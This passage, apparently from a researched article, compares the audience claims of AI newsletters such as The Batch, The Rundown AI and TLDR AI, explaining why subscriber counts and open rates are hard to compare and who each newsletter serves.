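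The Deep View, a daily AI newsletter founded in 2023, has published audience figures that count different things. In a December press release announcing a new editor-in-chief, The Deep View (2025) reported more than 600,000 newsletter subscribers and, in the company description at the end, claimed over 1 million "subscribers and followers across multiple platforms". An older advertising page, The Deep View's *We're Building the Go-To, Trusted Brand for Everything AI*, lists 550,000 "total readers" and a "total monthly footprint" of 10 million, but doesn't explain what a footprint is. Even the word "subscribers" can be misleading, since a job advertisement, The Deep View's *Senior Writer*, counted 500,000 of them across the company's newsletter, podcast and social media accounts.

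Opens come closer to measuring readers, but they are unreliable. A publisher usually puts a tiny, invisible image in each email and records an open when the recipient's email program downloads it. This misses people who block images. It also counts some people who never looked at the email, because Apple's Mail app can download the images in advance. Dupple's *Best AI Newsletters to Advertise In (2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that publishes competing newsletters, warns that Apple's feature inflates open rates and that email services count opens differently.

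A newsletter can have many more subscribers than people who open each issue. Dupple found that Ben's Bites, a newsletter popular with start-up founders, advertised more than 150,000 subscribers on one page. The Ben's Bites brochure for advertisers listed 120,000 active subscribers, of whom an average of 37,000 opened each issue. That is 31 percent of the active list and about a quarter of the 150,000.

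TLDR's *Reach AI buyers where they actually pay attention* gives an open rate of 44 percent for TLDR AI, a daily newsletter for engineers and researchers. If DeepLearning.AI emailed The Batch to 2 million people and had the same open rate, about 880,000 of them would open each issue. The number would be 820,000 at the 41 percent rate that beehiiv's *The State of Newsletters 2026* gives for newsletters sent with beehiiv's software, and about 620,000 at the rate for Ben's Bites. DeepLearning.AI has not published an open rate, so the real number could be well outside this range.

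DeepLearning.AI may have had no reason to publish detailed readership figures. Most of the detailed figures for other newsletters come from pages that sell advertising, where publishers have to persuade companies that people will see their ads. Dupple found nothing about advertising on The Batch's website, which fits with the newsletter's habit of promoting DeepLearning.AI's own products. The lack of detail makes the 2 million figure impossible to check, though it doesn't suggest that the figure is false.

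### Is it the largest?

The table compares The Batch with four daily newsletters, using the publishers' own figures. The figures in the second and third columns, except The Batch's, were current in November 2026.

| Newsletter | Stated audience | Stated open rate | Larger total from the same publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Rundown AI | 2.1 million subscribers | 54.8% | 3.5 million across its newsletters |
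| TLDR AI | 1.15 million subscribers | 47% | 8 million across 14 newsletters |
| Superhuman AI | Over 1 million readers | 45% or 49%, on different pages | 1.3 million with a second newsletter |
| The Deep View | 750,000 readers | None | 1 million across several platforms (2025) |
| The Batch (weekly) | "Reaches over 2 million" | None | None |

The closest competitor is The Rundown AI, which comes out from Monday to Friday. Its publisher calls the same 2.1 million people "subscribers" in a heading and "daily active readers" in the text below. At an open rate of 54.8 percent, only about 1.15 million of them open a given issue, so they can't all be daily readers. The publisher tells advertisers to expect between 900,000 and 1 million views of an advertisement.

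The Rundown AI's total of 3.5 million probably counts some people more than once. The publisher claimed over 2.5 million subscribers on an earlier version of its advertising page, *Why Work With Us?*, which listed newsletters on AI (1.7 million), technology (500,000) and robotics (375,000). Those add up to just under 2.6 million, so the publisher seems to have added the lists together, which would count a person who took all three newsletters three times. The lists on the current page add up to about 3.2 million, and the publisher doesn't account for the other 300,000. TLDR's *Reach over 8 million tech professionals* gives a total for 14 newsletters, and that total may also count some people more than once.

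The Rundown AI has 2.1 million subscribers and The Batch has a reach of "over 2 million", but these figures are too close, and subscribers and reach are too different, to show which newsletter is bigger. DeepLearning.AI may have had a stronger case when it first claimed to have the most subscribers in the world. The Tilt, a publication for people who make a living from online content, reports that Superhuman AI was calling itself the world's largest AI newsletter in 2024, with over 800,000 subscribers. The Batch was more than twice as large if it already had 2 million, but that is far from certain because the company gave no number at the time.

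GenAI.Works has since reported a higher figure than any of these for its LinkedIn newsletter, The Atlas, which it said had 3,151,421 subscribers in April 2026. The figure comes from its *Top 12 AI Newsletters to Follow in 2026*, which puts The Atlas first and omits both The Batch and The Rundown AI. LinkedIn newsletters also attract subscribers more easily because LinkedIn shows them in people's feeds. Still, 3.15 million is more than DeepLearning.AI has claimed in these advertisements, so The Batch could have had the most subscribers in 2026 only if LinkedIn newsletters are excluded.

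The claim to be the largest *weekly* newsletter is easier to believe. A weekly ranking excludes all four dailies in the table, as well as The Atlas, which GenAI.Works lists as biweekly. The largest weekly on that list is AI Frontier, with about 847,000 subscribers. Francis gives 436,000 for One Useful Thing, a roughly weekly newsletter by the business professor Ethan Mollick, and 213,000 for Deep Learning Weekly. The Batch would be larger than all three even if only half of its 2 million were subscribers. But if Francis's "hundreds of thousands" is right, it could be smaller than AI Frontier and perhaps One Useful Thing.

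Published subscriber counts for the same newsletter vary so much that small differences between these newsletters mean little. For TLDR AI, Francis gives 920,000 subscribers and GenAI.Works gives 1.25 million, with the publisher's own numbers in between. For Superhuman AI, the *Superhuman AI* page on the advertising marketplace BuySellAds lists 800,000 and Francis gives 1.5 million. Some of these figures are probably old.

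### Who the newsletters are for

Most of the big daily AI newsletters are for people who want to use AI at work but don't build it. The Rundown AI's publisher says 45.9 percent of its readers are founders or executives, and 48 percent are most interested in new tools and products. Superhuman AI offers news and lessons on AI tools in "just 3 minutes a day", and its issues in early 2026 included guides to summarising meetings with ChatGPT and writing popular LinkedIn posts.

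The Batch describes itself as being for "engineers, executives, and enthusiasts", but its job notices mention only machine learning professionals and students. Its long items suit those two groups better than they suit busy executives. The four news items in the spring 2026 issue on Nvidia's open models total about 3,200 words, or about 13 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute, not counting Ng's letter. Reading Superhuman AI for three minutes every day takes 21 minutes a week. So The Batch does not necessarily take more time to read, but it covers only a few subjects, in enough detail to explain how a model works or how researchers tested it.

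Ng considers this depth important for engineers. In the June 2025 issue of The Batch in which he promoted the newsletter, *FLUX.1 Kontext's Consistent Characters, Benchmarking Costs Climb, Mary Meeker's Action-Packed AI Report*, he wrote that people who get most of their AI news from social media keep up less well because it usually lacks the necessary depth.

Among daily newsletters, TLDR AI has the readership most similar to The Batch's. Its publisher says it is for machine learning engineers, data scientists and researchers, and it covers research and product launches in short summaries. Unlike The Batch, TLDR names its editors, who include a member of Anthropic's safeguards team and a machine learning engineer at Adobe. This lets readers see where the editors might have conflicts of interest.

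Other newsletters give more space to policy and safety. The best known is *Import AI*, a weekly by Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic. Francis reports that it has run since 2016 and has more than 116,000 subscribers. Like *The Batch*, it summarises research for readers who know something about the field, but it has long treated politics as part of the same subject. One 2018 issue covered a set of images for training robots to navigate rooms, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and an IBM proposal that companies publish safety and performance documents for their AI services. It also included a short story by Clark about propaganda bots stranded on an island.

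Clark was already dividing his items with labels such as "Results" and "Why it matters" in that issue, a year before The Batch began. The labels are too common to show that The Batch copied him. A more important difference is that Clark writes everything under his own name, so readers know whose opinions they are reading. His position at Anthropic gives him a conflict of interest at least as serious as Ng's seat on Amazon's board.

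The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes a newsletter for people without a technical background, with a narrower focus on the dangers of AI and attempts to reduce them. Readers will find more of the case for taking extinction risks seriously there than in The Batch, where Ng has argued the opposite for years.

### Does anyone quote it?

A large audience doesn't prove that a newsletter has much influence. One sign of influence would be journalists using it as a source. On 17 September 2026, Constantin reported in The Next Web that Ng had called warnings of human extinction "much more science fiction than science". Ng's letter in The Batch made the same argument, but it appeared a day later, so the article doesn't show that journalists use the newsletter as a source.

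Constantin took the remark from an interview Ng gave to Bloomberg TV, not from the newsletter or Ng's social media posts. For background, Constantin used Ng's December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, which put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. The article is good evidence that journalists care what Ng thinks, but it provides little evidence about The Batch, since a founder of Google Brain and Coursera would get that attention without a newsletter.

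There is better evidence that some subscribers read it closely. In 2020, Ng asked about the AI community's values and received 55 pages of replies. These took effort to write, although about a hundred people could have written them all.

Francis also recommends The Batch as the first choice for academic and research readers, ahead of Deep Learning Weekly. He calls it "hype-free", repeating DeepLearning.AI's marketing, and says its writers "actually build the models". But the job notices asked for graduate students and postdocs to summarise other people's research.
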